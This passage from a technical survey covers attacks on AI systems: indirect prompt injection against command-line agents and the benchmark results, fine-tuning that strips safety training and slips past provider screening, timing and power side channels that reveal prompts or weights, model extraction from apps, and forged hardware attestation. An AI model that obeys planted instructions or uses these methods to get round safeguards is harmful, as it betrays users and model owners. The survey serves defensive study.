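
These results are only partly reassuring. Two combinations worked every time, including one for which the original paper had reported a success rate below 20%. An attacker who can test patterns on the same model of car beforehand could keep only those that work. The commercial tests also covered only attempts to hide signs, so the 6.67% figure doesn't measure how often those cars would accept a false one.

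### Instructions planted in content

Many applications collect text from outside sources and pass it to a language model. An attacker who can write to one of those sources can plant instructions in it, a technique called indirect prompt injection. For example, if a shop's chatbot reads product reviews, an attacker could post a review containing an instruction to recommend a different shop. The attacker needs no account with the model's provider and never sends the model a query.

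The attack works because the model receives the combined text as one sequence of tokens. Zhou and colleagues point out that nothing in current models enforces a boundary between the developer's instructions, the user's question and the fetched text. Training can teach a model to give outside text less authority, but this learned tendency sometimes fails.

The damage depends on what the application can do. A chatbot that only writes answers can mislead its user, but an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with software tools, may have access to the user's files, passwords and e-mail. If it follows a planted instruction, it acts with the user's permissions.

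*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that use a computer's command line. Its benchmark has 40 long tasks, such as fixing a program or deploying a system, and 56 attacks, whose aims include stealing credentials, corrupting data and installing untrusted software. The researchers planted instructions in places an agent would normally look, including file names, configuration files and the output of other programs. Each agent ran in an isolated environment and could issue one command per turn.

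An attack counted as successful only if it influenced the agent's actions or decisions, not if the agent merely noticed or quoted the planted text. Across 19 models and 26,220 runs without added defences, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time according to a language model that judged the records, and 15.4% according to automatic checks of the results, such as whether a protected file had changed. The judge's rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%.

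The average isn't a good estimate for today's leading systems. The 19 models include small and old ones, such as Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-3.5-Turbo. OpenAI and Anthropic have also since superseded their newest models in the set, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models that scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, were only slightly less vulnerable (a correlation of −0.28).

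No model explicitly refused in more than 1% of runs. When an attack failed, the agent usually carried on with its work or missed the instruction, so users would rarely have received a warning that someone had tried to hijack the task.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested defences. On a set of cases where attacks often succeeded, safety classifiers built for chat let through about 44%. Adding protective instructions to the agent's prompt worked much better, cutting the success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, but it made some models worse at their ordinary tasks.

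*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 indirect prompt injection attempts against 13 frontier models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the competition counted every attempt, including early drafts, and used different models and tasks. Its low success rates also understate the risk, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. The number of attempts an attacker can make before someone notices would be a better measure of safety.

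The organisers also published 95 attacks that worked against a Qwen model but didn't transfer to any of the closed models. An attack developed on one language model can therefore fail on another, but these examples can't be used to estimate how often that happens, because the organisers released only attacks that hadn't transferred.

Since no model in either study resisted every attack, an application's developer shouldn't rely on the model alone. Restricting the agent's permissions can limit the damage even when an attack on the model succeeds. An agent that can't send e-mail can't leak a password by e-mail, and requiring approval gives the user a chance to stop a payment or a file deletion. Requiring approval also makes the agent less convenient, because people use agents largely to avoid approving every step.

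Planted text does not change the model's weights and affects only the applications that read it. It can still reach many people, since a popular document or software package may enter thousands of sessions. Its instructions stop working when someone removes the text, unless an agent has already copied them into its notes or changed a file that later sessions use.

### Customised copies from a fine-tuning service

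A customer of a fine-tuning service uploads example questions with the desired answers, and the provider trains a new version of the model on them. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets the minimum at ten examples. When the job finishes, the customer receives an identifier to use in later API requests.

Microsoft fine-tunes its customers' models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which stores the changes in an adapter. For a weight matrix **W** in the base model, the customised version uses

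**W**′ = **W** + **B** · **A**

where **B** and **A** are two much smaller matrices. If **W** has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, **B** has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, **A** has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Training changes only these numbers and leaves **W** as it was.

The change therefore reaches only that customer's copy. To affect a shop's customers, an intruder who steals the shop's API key and fine-tunes a model in its account would also have to change the settings of the shop's chatbot, which otherwise continues to request the old model by name.

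For this reason, a malicious customer is more likely to use the service to get a compliant model for private use than to sabotage other people's models. The altered copy puts users at risk if the customer builds a product for them on it. Later sections cover attacks that change the model everyone uses by editing its stored weights or training data, or by flipping bits in memory.

### From ten examples to automated screening

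In the best-known demonstration, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples through OpenAI's ordinary service for less than $0.20 (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023). The resulting model complied with nearly any harmful instruction. The test questions covered 11 categories prohibited by OpenAI's or Meta's policies, and most were unrelated to the ten examples.

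Developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to teach these models when to refuse, so it was surprising that ten examples could undo so much of that training. Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on ordinary public datasets weakened the safeguards, though to a lesser extent, so a well-meaning company could make its chatbot less safe by accident. The researchers told OpenAI about their results before publishing them.

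The attack can no longer be carried out as it was in 2023. Providers have since added checks before and after training, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* notice set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Microsoft checks both the training data and the resulting model when customers fine-tune GPT-4, GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, according to *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. It first scans the uploaded data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds material above a set severity. After training, it holds simulated conversations with the new model. If too many answers are harmful, the customer can't deploy the model and doesn't pay for the training.

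After fine-tuning, OpenAI tests each model in 13 categories, including illicit advice, harassment and sensitive data. Each category has its own threshold, and OpenAI blocks a model that fails too many test questions. It also tells the customer which categories caused the failure. This helps honest customers correct their datasets, but it also gives dishonest ones some guidance.

Scanning fine-tuning data works best when individual examples are visibly harmful. In February 2025, Davies, Winsor and colleagues reported in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* that harmless-looking data could introduce harmful behaviour and get past OpenAI's detection. Testing the fine-tuned model catches some of what scanning misses, but a model may behave normally on standard questions and misbehave only in conditions that the attacker knows.

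Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, tried a more active check. They gave a Claude Sonnet 4 agent the customer's dataset, the original model and the customised one, and asked it to investigate and assign a risk score from 0 to 10. The agent could read examples, ask both models the same questions and design further tests based on what it found in the data.

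The researchers tested the agent on eight published attacks that had passed the existing checks on OpenAI's service, and on five harmless customised models. With all its tools, the agent caught 56.2% of the harmful cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%. This result doesn't measure how many simpler attempts OpenAI blocks, because the researchers picked attacks that had already got through.

The 1% false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because it reflects a single false alarm in 100 audits of the five harmless models. When Egler and colleagues set the threshold high enough to avoid any false alarms, the same agent caught only 6.2% of the harmful cases, while an agent with fewer tools caught 45.3%. A provider would need to test both agents on many more harmless datasets before choosing between them. Some apparent false alarms may have been justified, because fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken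 a model's safeguards.

Screening still had gaps in April 2026. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI consistently blocked one known attack on its GPT-4.1 models but let another through. After the second attack, four models complied with 55% to 82% of harmful test requests.

Stricter checks would also block more honest customers. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complained that a dataset for planning data analysis had passed the safety tests once and later failed with the same settings. According to a reply, OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again. One complaint can't show how common such errors are, but it illustrates why providers can't keep lowering the threshold until every attack fails.

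OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never used the service, and on 2 July it excluded those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can't start new jobs from 6 January 2027. OpenAI didn't cite attacks as a reason in its notice. Fine-tuned models, including any harmful ones that passed the checks earlier, will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models.

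Other services remain open. Microsoft (2026) expanded its service in April by making training for OpenAI's o4-mini model available from more than 13 regions and adding new ways to grade a model's answers during training.

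## Reading a model from timing, power use and radio emissions

A computer running a model answers some requests faster than others, draws more power for some calculations, and emits weak radio waves as its circuits switch. These unintended signals are called side channels if someone can use them to work out what the computer is processing.

Customers and network eavesdroppers can observe some side channels from anywhere, but these mostly expose other people's text. To recover a model's weights, researchers have so far needed to put a probe on or beside the chip.

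### Delays and packet sizes

A language model computes intermediate results for every token in a prompt. A service can cache these results and start answering sooner when a new prompt begins with the same tokens as a recent one. If customers share the cache, one of them can guess how another's prompt begins and send that text, and a fast response suggests that the guess was right.

This is how Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, found the shared caches at seven of 17 providers mentioned earlier. They used one of their own accounts to send a prompt of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else would have sent. They then used another of their accounts to send a prompt with the same first 95%, and compared the delay with the delay for entirely new prompts. Each test cost less than $9.

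Confirming a guess is much easier than reading an unknown prompt. Gu and colleagues couldn't recover prompts token by token, because they couldn't reliably detect one extra matching token. They also couldn't repeat a measurement, since each guess entered the cache and made the next attempt fast even if the guess was wrong. However, Zhou and colleagues describe an attack called PromptPeek that did reconstruct other users' prompts token by token, on open-source serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang.

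The delays also revealed the architecture of text-embedding-3-small, an OpenAI model that turns text into lists of numbers. In a "decoder-only" model, the calculation for each token uses only the tokens before it, so the earlier results stay valid when the ending changes. In an "encoder" model, each token's calculation uses the whole text, so a new ending changes all the results. The researchers saw faster responses even when the endings differed, so the model is almost certainly decoder-only. OpenAI had not published this design detail, but it reveals none of the model's weights.

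At least five providers made changes after hearing from the researchers. The simplest fix is a separate cache for each user, and Gu and colleagues expect it to keep most of the speed benefit because different users rarely send prompts with the same long opening. More speed may be lost where many users share an opening. Zhou and colleagues cite a system called SafeKV, which shares only the cached text it classifies as harmless and handled up to 2.66 times as much traffic as separate caches. Neither fix hides the architecture, because customers can still time their own prompts.

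Encrypted traffic also leaks information through message length, because encryption hides the content but adds only a roughly constant number of bytes. Chat services usually send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. If each packet carries one token, an eavesdropper can tell a four-letter token such as "milk" from a three-letter one such as "tea". In one experiment that Zhou and colleagues cite, a model trained on such lengths reconstructed 29% of commercial assistants' responses.

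A service can send several tokens in each packet to hide their individual lengths. But as *NetEcho* (2025) points out, an eavesdropper still sees the total length of each group. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of packets from 28 language models to distinguish conversations about whether money laundering is legal from conversations on unrelated topics. For 17 of the models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that combines how many target conversations a classifier finds with how many of its alarms are correct.

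For 17 models, McDonald and Bar Or also projected that if only one conversation in about 10,000 was on the target topic, an eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of these conversations without any false alarms. This projection is uncertain because they had at most 11,716 unrelated conversations per model. A classifier that wrongly flagged one unrelated conversation in 100,000 would probably have raised no false alarms in their data. But if it found 10% of the target conversations in the projected scenario, about half of its alarms would be false.

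Adding random padding, grouping tokens and sending dummy packets each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it. The attack is a serious problem for users in countries where certain topics are dangerous to discuss. Attackers cannot use it to steal a model, because the weights never travel over the customer's connection.

### Finding the architecture from radio emissions

A chip's power use and radio emissions change as it works through a network's layers, and different kinds of layer produce different patterns. AlphaGalileo's *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models* describes how researchers placed a probe on a TPU, a chip built for neural networks. They compared the recorded signal with a database of signals from other models to identify the architecture and the details of each layer. The attacker needs access to the target device while it runs the model, and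 also needs a second device of the same type.

Researchers from South Korea, Singapore and China have since done something similar from much further away. According to Nanowerk's *Single antenna can steal AI model blueprints through walls* (2026), their ModelSpy system works from up to six metres away, even through walls, with an antenna small enough to hide in a bag.

Nanowerk writes that the system reveals "layer configurations and parameter settings". These settings are probably design choices, such as the size of a layer, rather than weights, since the paper's title, quoted in AlphaGalileo's *AI Blueprints Stolen with a Single Antenna... Countermeasures Also Proposed*, refers only to "model architecture snooping". A thief who knows only the architecture can't run the model, but most attacks on the weights start from that knowledge.

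### Correlation power analysis

In the 1990s, researchers began using power measurements to recover secret keys from smartcards. A later version of the technique, correlation power analysis, can also recover a neural network's weights.

Chips store numbers as bits, and moving a number with many 1-bits tends to use more power than moving one with few. The attacker sends known inputs, guesses a weight, and calculates how many 1-bits the product of that weight and each input would have. If the guess is right, these counts should rise and fall with the measured power.

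Suppose the attacker has narrowed a weight down to 3 or 5 and sends the inputs 1, 3 and 5.

| Input | Product if the weight is 3 | 1-bits | Product if the weight is 5 | 1-bits | Measured power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (binary 11) | 2 | 5 (binary 101) | 2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 9 (binary 1001) | 2 | 15 (binary 1111) | 4 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 15 (binary 1111) | 4 | 25 (binary 11001) | 3 | 3.1 |

The attacker compares each column of predictions *h* with the measurements *m* by computing their correlation:

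*r* = Σᵢ (*h*ᵢ − *h̄*)(*m*ᵢ − *m̄*) / √( Σᵢ (*h*ᵢ − *h̄*)² · Σᵢ (*m*ᵢ − *m̄*)² )

where *h̄* and *m̄* are the averages. The result is 1 if the two rise and fall in perfect proportion and about 0 if they are unrelated. Here it is 0.06 for a weight of 3 and 0.998 for a weight of 5, so the weight is almost certainly 5. The units of measurement don't matter, because multiplying all the measurements by the same positive number leaves the correlation unchanged.

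Real signals are far noisier because the chip is doing many other things at the same time. With *N* measurements, a wrong guess typically shows a correlation of about 1/√*N* by chance. If the right guess has a true correlation of only 0.002, chance correlations are typically just as large at 250,000 measurements, so the attacker needs many more to distinguish the right guess from the wrong ones.

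A neuron adds up many products, so its final result depends on many unknown weights. But the chip computes the sum in steps:

*s*ⱼ = *s*ⱼ₋₁ + *w*ⱼ · *x*ⱼ

where *x*ⱼ is an input, *w*ⱼ its weight and *s*ⱼ the running total. The first total depends on one weight. Once the attacker knows it, the next total contains only one new unknown, and so on. Attackers often predict the number of bits that flip when a new total overwrites the old one, instead of counting 1-bits. For example, replacing 7 (0111) with 8 (1000) flips all four bits, even though 8 has only one 1-bit.

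### Weights from small Nvidia boards

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) used this technique on two Nvidia Jetson boards, small computers with a graphics processor for devices such as cameras and drones. They assumed that the attacker holds the device, knows the network's architecture and has an identical board to practise on.

The researchers removed the heat sink and placed a probe near the chip to pick up its electromagnetic field, which varies with its power use. They also reverse-engineered Nvidia's software to learn the order in which the chip adds up products. On the practice board, they varied one weight at a time to see when the signal changed, so they knew which part of each recording to analyse.

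Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of EfficientNet, a widely used image-recognition network, on the older board, the Jetson Nano. Collecting the measurements took ten days. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of such attacks, puts the number of measurements at around 15 million, while the researchers themselves report needing at most 20 million for any parameter.

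The analysis took about six minutes per weight, or around 40 days for all 9,564 on one machine. More layers shouldn't require more measurements, but they do require more computing. At the same speed, each million parameters would take about 11 years on one machine, and EfficientNet has several million. The work is easy to divide among machines, and the researchers thought a well-funded company or government could extract the full model, though they could not do so themselves.

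The newer Jetson Orin Nano stored the weights as 8-bit numbers, each with 256 possible values. The researchers recovered 316 weights, all in the first layer. This took 300,000 measurements on average and 3 million at most. From the second layer on, the chip added four products in one step, so an attacker would have to consider 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, combinations. An attacker who can set three of the four inputs to zero needs to consider only 256 values, but controlling the inputs to a deeper layer is difficult.

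Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (*Kraken*, 2026) attacked the Orin Nano again under harder conditions. They ran it at 920 MHz instead of 625 MHz and used its Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small matrices quickly. Most modern networks rely on such circuits, which do more calculations at once and so make each one harder to pick out. The researchers recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small two-layer image network, choosing inputs so that only one weight affected each result.

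The researchers made better use of each measurement in two ways. A Tensor Core instruction multiplies the same weight by 16 different inputs at once. The earlier method predicted the bit flips from one of these products and treated the other 15 as noise, whereas the new one adds up the predictions for all 16. The chip also reuses each weight as it scans the image, so the researchers could combine several moments from one recording. By combining three moments, they recovered one weight after just over 10,000 measurements.

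The average improvement is less clear. The paper gives the average number of measurements as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next, and contrasts this with "millions" for BarraCUDA. But BarraCUDA averaged 300,000 for 8-bit weights on the Orin Nano. Compared with that result, the new attack needed between a third as many measurements and the same number, which is still progress given the faster clock and the Tensor Cores. The figure of 10,000 would be a much bigger advance, but it comes from a single weight.

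### An antenna one metre away

In a separate experiment, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues pointed an antenna at an Nvidia RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, while it ran the language model Llama 3.2 1B. They tuned a radio receiver to the card's usual clock frequency of 2,565 MHz. The clock emits a steady radio wave whose strength varies slightly with the data the chip is processing.

Researchers tested for leakage by recording the signal many times with one weight fixed and many times with that weight set at random. The two sets of recordings differed by more than chance would explain, so the signal depended on the weight. This kind of test doesn't reveal the weight's value.

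They then tried to find actual weights from one metre away, through a pane of glass. Each result the chip stored depended on eight weights, and the researchers assumed that the attacker already knew seven of them, which left 5,106 plausible values for the eighth. After 2 million recordings, the correct value ranked first in one of the model's matrices, fifth in another and twelfth in a third, so picking the top candidate each time would have given the right weight in only one of the three.

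The experiment therefore demonstrated leakage from a language model, not extraction of one. The researchers themselves call exploiting the signal "not yet practical".

An attacker who didn't already know seven of the weights would face 2¹²⁸ combinations of eight 16-bit numbers. The researchers describe a way to reduce this to about 2⁴⁴, or 18 trillion, for each weight. The attacker varies one input and holds the other seven constant, so that the seven unknown products add up to one unknown constant. But a language model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers, and a user can't change one number without changing the others. The researchers suggest that an attacker might have to force values inside the chip, for example with a laser, which would require close physical access.

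### Would a stolen adapter be enough?

Many companies fine-tune an open model with an adapter. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues argue that a thief targeting such a company needs to steal only the adapter, because the base model is public.

A matrix with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns contains about 4.2 million weights. A rank-8 adapter for that matrix has only 32,768, or 128 times fewer. At BarraCUDA's six minutes per weight, the analysis would take about 137 days on one machine for the adapter, compared with 48 years for the full matrix. The adapter may also be the only part of the model that the company keeps private, in which case an attacker who stole it would have the whole model.

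But companies usually adapt more than one matrix. A model with 16 layers and two adapted matrices of this size in each would have about a million adapter weights, which would raise the computing time to about 12 years.

The company can also add the adapter to the base weights before it deploys the model, so that the chip never handles the adapter's numbers separately. A thief still wouldn't need to recover the whole matrix, because the change to it has rank 8. Eight suitable rows and eight suitable columns, which together contain only 32,704 entries, determine the entire change. But the thief would need those entries precisely, and language models often store weights to only two or three significant digits, so rounding can hide a small change altogether.

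A bigger weakness in the argument is that having fewer weights to recover doesn't make each one easier to recover. The six-minute figure comes from an attack with about 35,000 candidates per weight. The researchers estimate 2⁴⁴ candidates for the language model, about 500 million times as many, and that estimate depends on inputs that a user can't supply. They recovered no adapter weights in their experiments. An adapter is a more realistic target than a whole model, but only if someone finds a way to measure individual multiplications inside the Tensor Cores.

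### Two experiments from October 2026

*Guess My Weight* (Fillo, Mikulec et al., 2026) recovered all 32 bits of one weight in a tiny network. BarraCUDA and Kraken had recovered 8-bit or 16-bit numbers.

The researchers measured what the leakage looks like instead of relying only on a general rule about 1-bits. They first recorded 50,000 runs of the network with known, randomly chosen weights. From these runs they built statistical templates of the power signal expected for each number of 1-bits in a product. They then measured the network with an unknown weight and looked for the value whose predicted signals best matched the measurements.

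The attack searched in stages because testing all 4.3 billion possible 32-bit numbers would have been slow. It tried 40,001 evenly spaced values between −2 and 2, examined the area around the best six, and finally compared 22,550 exact candidates. The hardest wrong answers to rule out were the true weight divided by 2, 4 or another power of two, because computers store these numbers with mostly the same bits as the true weight. The attack found the exact weight in 99% of trials with 171 measurements, and in every trial with 263 or more.

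This attack needed far fewer measurements than BarraCUDA's millions, largely because of the hardware. The target was a simple processor running at 7.37 MHz, roughly a hundredth of the Jetson boards' speed, and it carried out each multiplication as a series of slower software steps. The network had only 67 weights, and the researchers attacked the first multiplication, where they controlled the input. They also built the templates on the same board they attacked. A real thief would have to build them on a different board, whose signal may differ slightly, and the researchers haven't yet tested how much that matters.

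In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) held a probe to a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer, while it ran the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B. They wanted to recover the user's text rather than the weights, which are public. People often run a language model on their own device to keep such text private.

The researchers trained an image-recognition network on pictures of the recorded signal. The network was 97.2% accurate at identifying which of 50 health- and privacy-related words the model was writing. In another attack, they estimated the model's hidden state from the signal and multiplied it by the model's public final layer to get a score for each of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary. A thief who has copied a private model could in principle use its final layer in the same way to spy on that model's users.

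The second attack was much weaker on words missing from its training data. The correct word was among the top 100 candidates in 67% of cases, but never among the top five. Even so, a list of likely words can reveal that a conversation is about illness.

Alhalawani and colleagues also reconstructed the meaning of prompts, and the sensitive word appeared in 88.7% of the reconstructions. Every prompt asked the model to say "hello" followed by one word, so the test doesn't show how well the attack would work on a real conversation. The researchers also fixed the processor's speed and used a signal from the device to mark the start of each calculation, but a real attacker would have neither advantage.

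### Shielding, shuffling and masking

Metal shielding would keep the signal from reaching a distant antenna, but it offers much less protection against someone who owns the device and can open it. Nvidia acknowledged the BarraCUDA findings and advised users to prevent physical access. That advice is reasonable for a server room, but it doesn't help a company that sells cameras with its model inside, because any customer may be the attacker.

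Software can make the signal less useful, for example by shuffling the order of the multiplications. If a neuron has nine inputs and the chip processes them in random order, the target weight appears at the expected moment only one time in nine. The correlation falls to about a ninth, so the attacker needs roughly 81 times as many measurements, or about 24 million instead of 300,000. An attacker can avoid some of this increase by combining the signals from all nine moments.

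Another option is masking, which splits each secret number into random parts. To multiply a weight of 5 by an input of 3, the chip might pick the random number 12 and write 5 as 12 + (−7). It multiplies each part by 3 separately, then adds the results, 36 and −21, to get 15. It picks a new random number each time, so neither part alone reveals the weight. An attacker can still recover the weight by combining measurements of both parts, but this usually takes many more measurements.

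Masking in this form doubles the number of multiplications, and shuffling also takes time. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues warn that the delay may be unacceptable in real-time systems. For 16-bit weights, they also suggest starting each running total at the neuron's bias instead of at zero, which takes less computation than masking or shuffling. The attacker must then guess the bias and the first weight together, which raises the number of combinations from about 65,000 to 4.3 billion.

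### What changes in a data centre

Nobody in these studies extracted weights from a data-centre chip. Such a chip has many more processing units than a Jetson board, which has one or eight. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues expect that an attacker would need several probes to cover all the units when a large model keeps them busy. The attacker would also have to get a probe past the cooling system without overheating the chip, and a very large model is usually spread over several chips.

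Processing many requests together makes the attack only somewhat harder, at least on a small chip. On the Orin Nano, 500,000 measurements were enough when the board handled 16 inputs at a time, compared with an average of 300,000 when it handled one. But the researchers knew all 16 inputs, and in the RTX 4090 experiments the batch consisted of copies of the same input. On a commercial service, the other inputs come from other users, so the attacker wouldn't know them. The attacker's own prompt may also follow a system prompt that the attacker can't see.

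Larger models also take more computation to analyse. Even if an attacker solved all these problems and could analyse a weight every five minutes, as on the Orin Nano, a model with 1 billion weights would take about 9,500 years on one machine. It would take about a year on 10,000 machines, but anyone with that much hardware could train a model of that size instead.

An attacker close enough to put probes on a server's processors may have easier options than measuring emissions, such as tapping the connections to its memory.

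## Attacks on the memory of the machine that runs the model

An attacker who can read the memory that holds a running model's weights gets their exact values, without the long measurements needed to infer them from power use or radio emissions. An attacker with write access can change the model while it runs.

### Models that ship inside an app

Reading a model is easiest when the attacker owns the machine that runs it. For example, anyone can install a phone app, unpack it and look for the model file.

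In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), Sun, Sun and colleagues examined 46,753 Android apps from US and Chinese app stores. They found 1,468 that ran a model on the phone, and 602 of these (41%) left it unencrypted. To detect encryption, they measured how unpredictable each file's bytes were on a scale from 0 to 8. Encrypted files score almost 8, while most ordinary model files in one of the stores scored between 3.5 and 7.5. The true number of apps with models is probably higher, because their program missed 30 of 219 such apps in a test.

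Encryption often failed to protect the models. The researchers ran the apps on their own phone and searched its memory for the decrypted model, which they report worked for 66% of the protected apps. They also report that the 18 different models they recovered appear in 347 apps, or 43% of those with protected models. The percentages probably differ because the researchers ran only some of the protected apps. One stolen model can affect many apps because developers often buy face or bank-card recognition from the same few suppliers.

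*Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) describes how researchers extracted a model from SafetyCore, an Android component that Google uses to detect sensitive images. They needed only to analyse stored files. Encrypting the model or downloading it for each use wouldn't have stopped them, because someone with full control of a phone can intercept the model when the app passes it to the software that runs it. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on models that run on phones, adds that custom encryption and unusual software still make extraction much harder in practice.

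The most recent measurement, from November 2026, covers Apple's own system models. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) reports readable weights in 368 (32%) of 1,137 model files and bundles collected from Apple's phones, tablets, computers and television boxes. The total includes identical copies from different devices. Some of the evidence is weak, since 43 of the 281 separate weight files passed the test for readable weights even though every number sampled from them was the same. The 32% and the earlier 41% don't show a trend, because one study counted Apple's files and the other counted Android apps.

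On a jailbroken virtual iPhone, changing 16 bytes in one weight file altered a model's answers to seven of eight test inputs, and the researchers saw no check that would have caught the edit. On an ordinary iPhone, these files are stored in a sealed, read-only part of the system that apps can't change.

A developer who can't stop others from copying a model can still try to prove that they copied it. *THEMIS* (2025) proposes that app stores watermark each model so that it gives chosen answers to specially marked inputs. The store would extract the model, rebuild it in an editable form, change some weights and repackage the app. An attacker can follow the same steps to plant a backdoor, so the method also shows how little protection the original file has.

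### Keeping part of the model in protected hardware

*TZ-LLM* (2025) suggests running a phone's language model inside TrustZone, a trusted execution environment, which is a protected area of Arm processors that the phone's ordinary operating system can't read. This addresses the weakness of file encryption because the decrypted weights stay in memory that the phone's owner can't inspect with ordinary software.

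Running a whole language model in a protected area takes extra time and memory, so some designs keep only part of the model there and scramble the rest. Huang and colleagues describe an attack, ArrowMatch, that recovers weights from these designs when the private model is based on a public one.

Suppose the scrambling shuffles the rows of a matrix and multiplies each row by a secret number. A public row of (3, 4) might have become (3.1, 3.9) after private training and (6.2, 7.8) after scrambling. The scrambled row is about twice as long as the public one but points in almost the same direction. The attacker can therefore tell which public row it came from and undo much of the scrambling.

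### Locking weights to approved servers

A company that puts its model on someone else's server has a similar problem, because the server's operator controls the operating system and can read ordinary memory. Confidential computing is meant to solve this by letting only approved hardware and software decrypt the weights. It usually works as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file to the server.
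2. The server starts a virtual machine inside a trusted execution environment. The processor encrypts everything that this virtual machine writes to main memory.
3. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software in the virtual machine and signs a statement containing it, known as an attestation. A protected Nvidia GPU signs a similar statement about itself.
4. The developer's key server checks the signatures, the fingerprint and whether the chips have the latest security updates.
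5. If everything is in order, the key server releases the decryption key in a form that only the virtual machine can read.

Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are the main versions for server processors. With any of them, someone who steals only the encrypted file can't run the model. But the key server releases the key when it receives a valid signature, without inspecting the machine itself, so anyone who can forge the signature can obtain the key.

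### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers disclosed an attack called TEE.fail that makes such forgeries possible. In *Poster*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe a small circuit board they built to fit between a DDR5 memory module and its slot. It passes the signals to a logic analyser, which records them. They built their setup for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

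The board sees only encrypted data, but Intel's encryption is deterministic. Its result depends on only three things:

*c* = *E*(*k*, *a*, *m*)

Here *m* is a 16-byte block of data, *a* is its address in memory, *k* is the encryption key and *c* is the encrypted block. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted blocks are identical.

Suppose a program repeatedly stores either "yes" or "no" at one address, and the attacker sees encrypted blocks that begin 7F, 7F, C2, 7F. The attacker can't decrypt them but can tell that the third value differs from the others. If the attacker knows that the first value was "yes", the sequence must be "yes, yes, no, yes".

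Chuang and colleagues used this weakness to steal a key that Intel processors use for attestation. To sign a statement, the software multiplies a point on a curve by a secret random number, *n*. It processes *n* a few bits at a time and uses each group of bits to pick an entry from a table. If each group has four bits, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit number takes 64 steps. The attacker records the encrypted form of all 16 entries and learns four bits of *n* at each step by seeing which entry the software uses.

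Anyone who knows *n* can calculate the signing key *d* from the finished signature:

*d* = (*s* · *n* − *z*) / *r*

The signature consists of *r* and *s*, and *z* is a number computed from the signed message. The calculation uses remainders after division by a large public number, but each step is quick. One signing operation was enough to reveal the key.

Researchers stole a signing key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. Both SGX and TDX attestations depend on this key, so the researchers could use it to sign false attestations for any computer, including one with no protection.

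They also got around Nvidia's GPU protection without stealing a key from a GPU. They presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own and forged the processor's statement to go with it. This let them pass the checks while running GPU work without protection. They demonstrated this on two applications, one of them an interface for a language model.

The attacker needs both physical access, to insert the board, and administrator-level control of the server's software. The board monitors only one memory channel, while Intel requires at least eight memory modules for SGX and TDX. The researchers therefore changed the operating system to place the data they wanted on the monitored module. They also had to force data out of the processor's caches, because the board can't read data that stays inside the processor. A remote hacker can't carry out the theft, nor can a technician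 who can't change the server's software, but someone who already has a stolen signing key can use it from anywhere.

### Could the same tap read the weights?

An operator with a stolen signing key could send a false attestation to a developer's key server, receive the decryption key and decrypt the weights on an ordinary machine. This would yield a perfect copy of a model of any size. Chuang and colleagues don't report stealing a model.

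Reading the weights through the tap would be much harder. An encrypted block of 16 bytes holds eight 16-bit weights, which have 2¹²⁸ possible combinations, so the attacker can't build a dictionary as they can for "yes" and "no". A large model's weights are also in the GPU's own memory most of the time, where the attacker can't observe them with a board in the processor's memory slot.

Encrypted data in memory can also sometimes leak enough information for an attacker to extract the weights. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that did this. Forging an attestation is still the greater danger for large models, because it doesn't take more work when a model has more weights.

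### WireTap and Battering RAM

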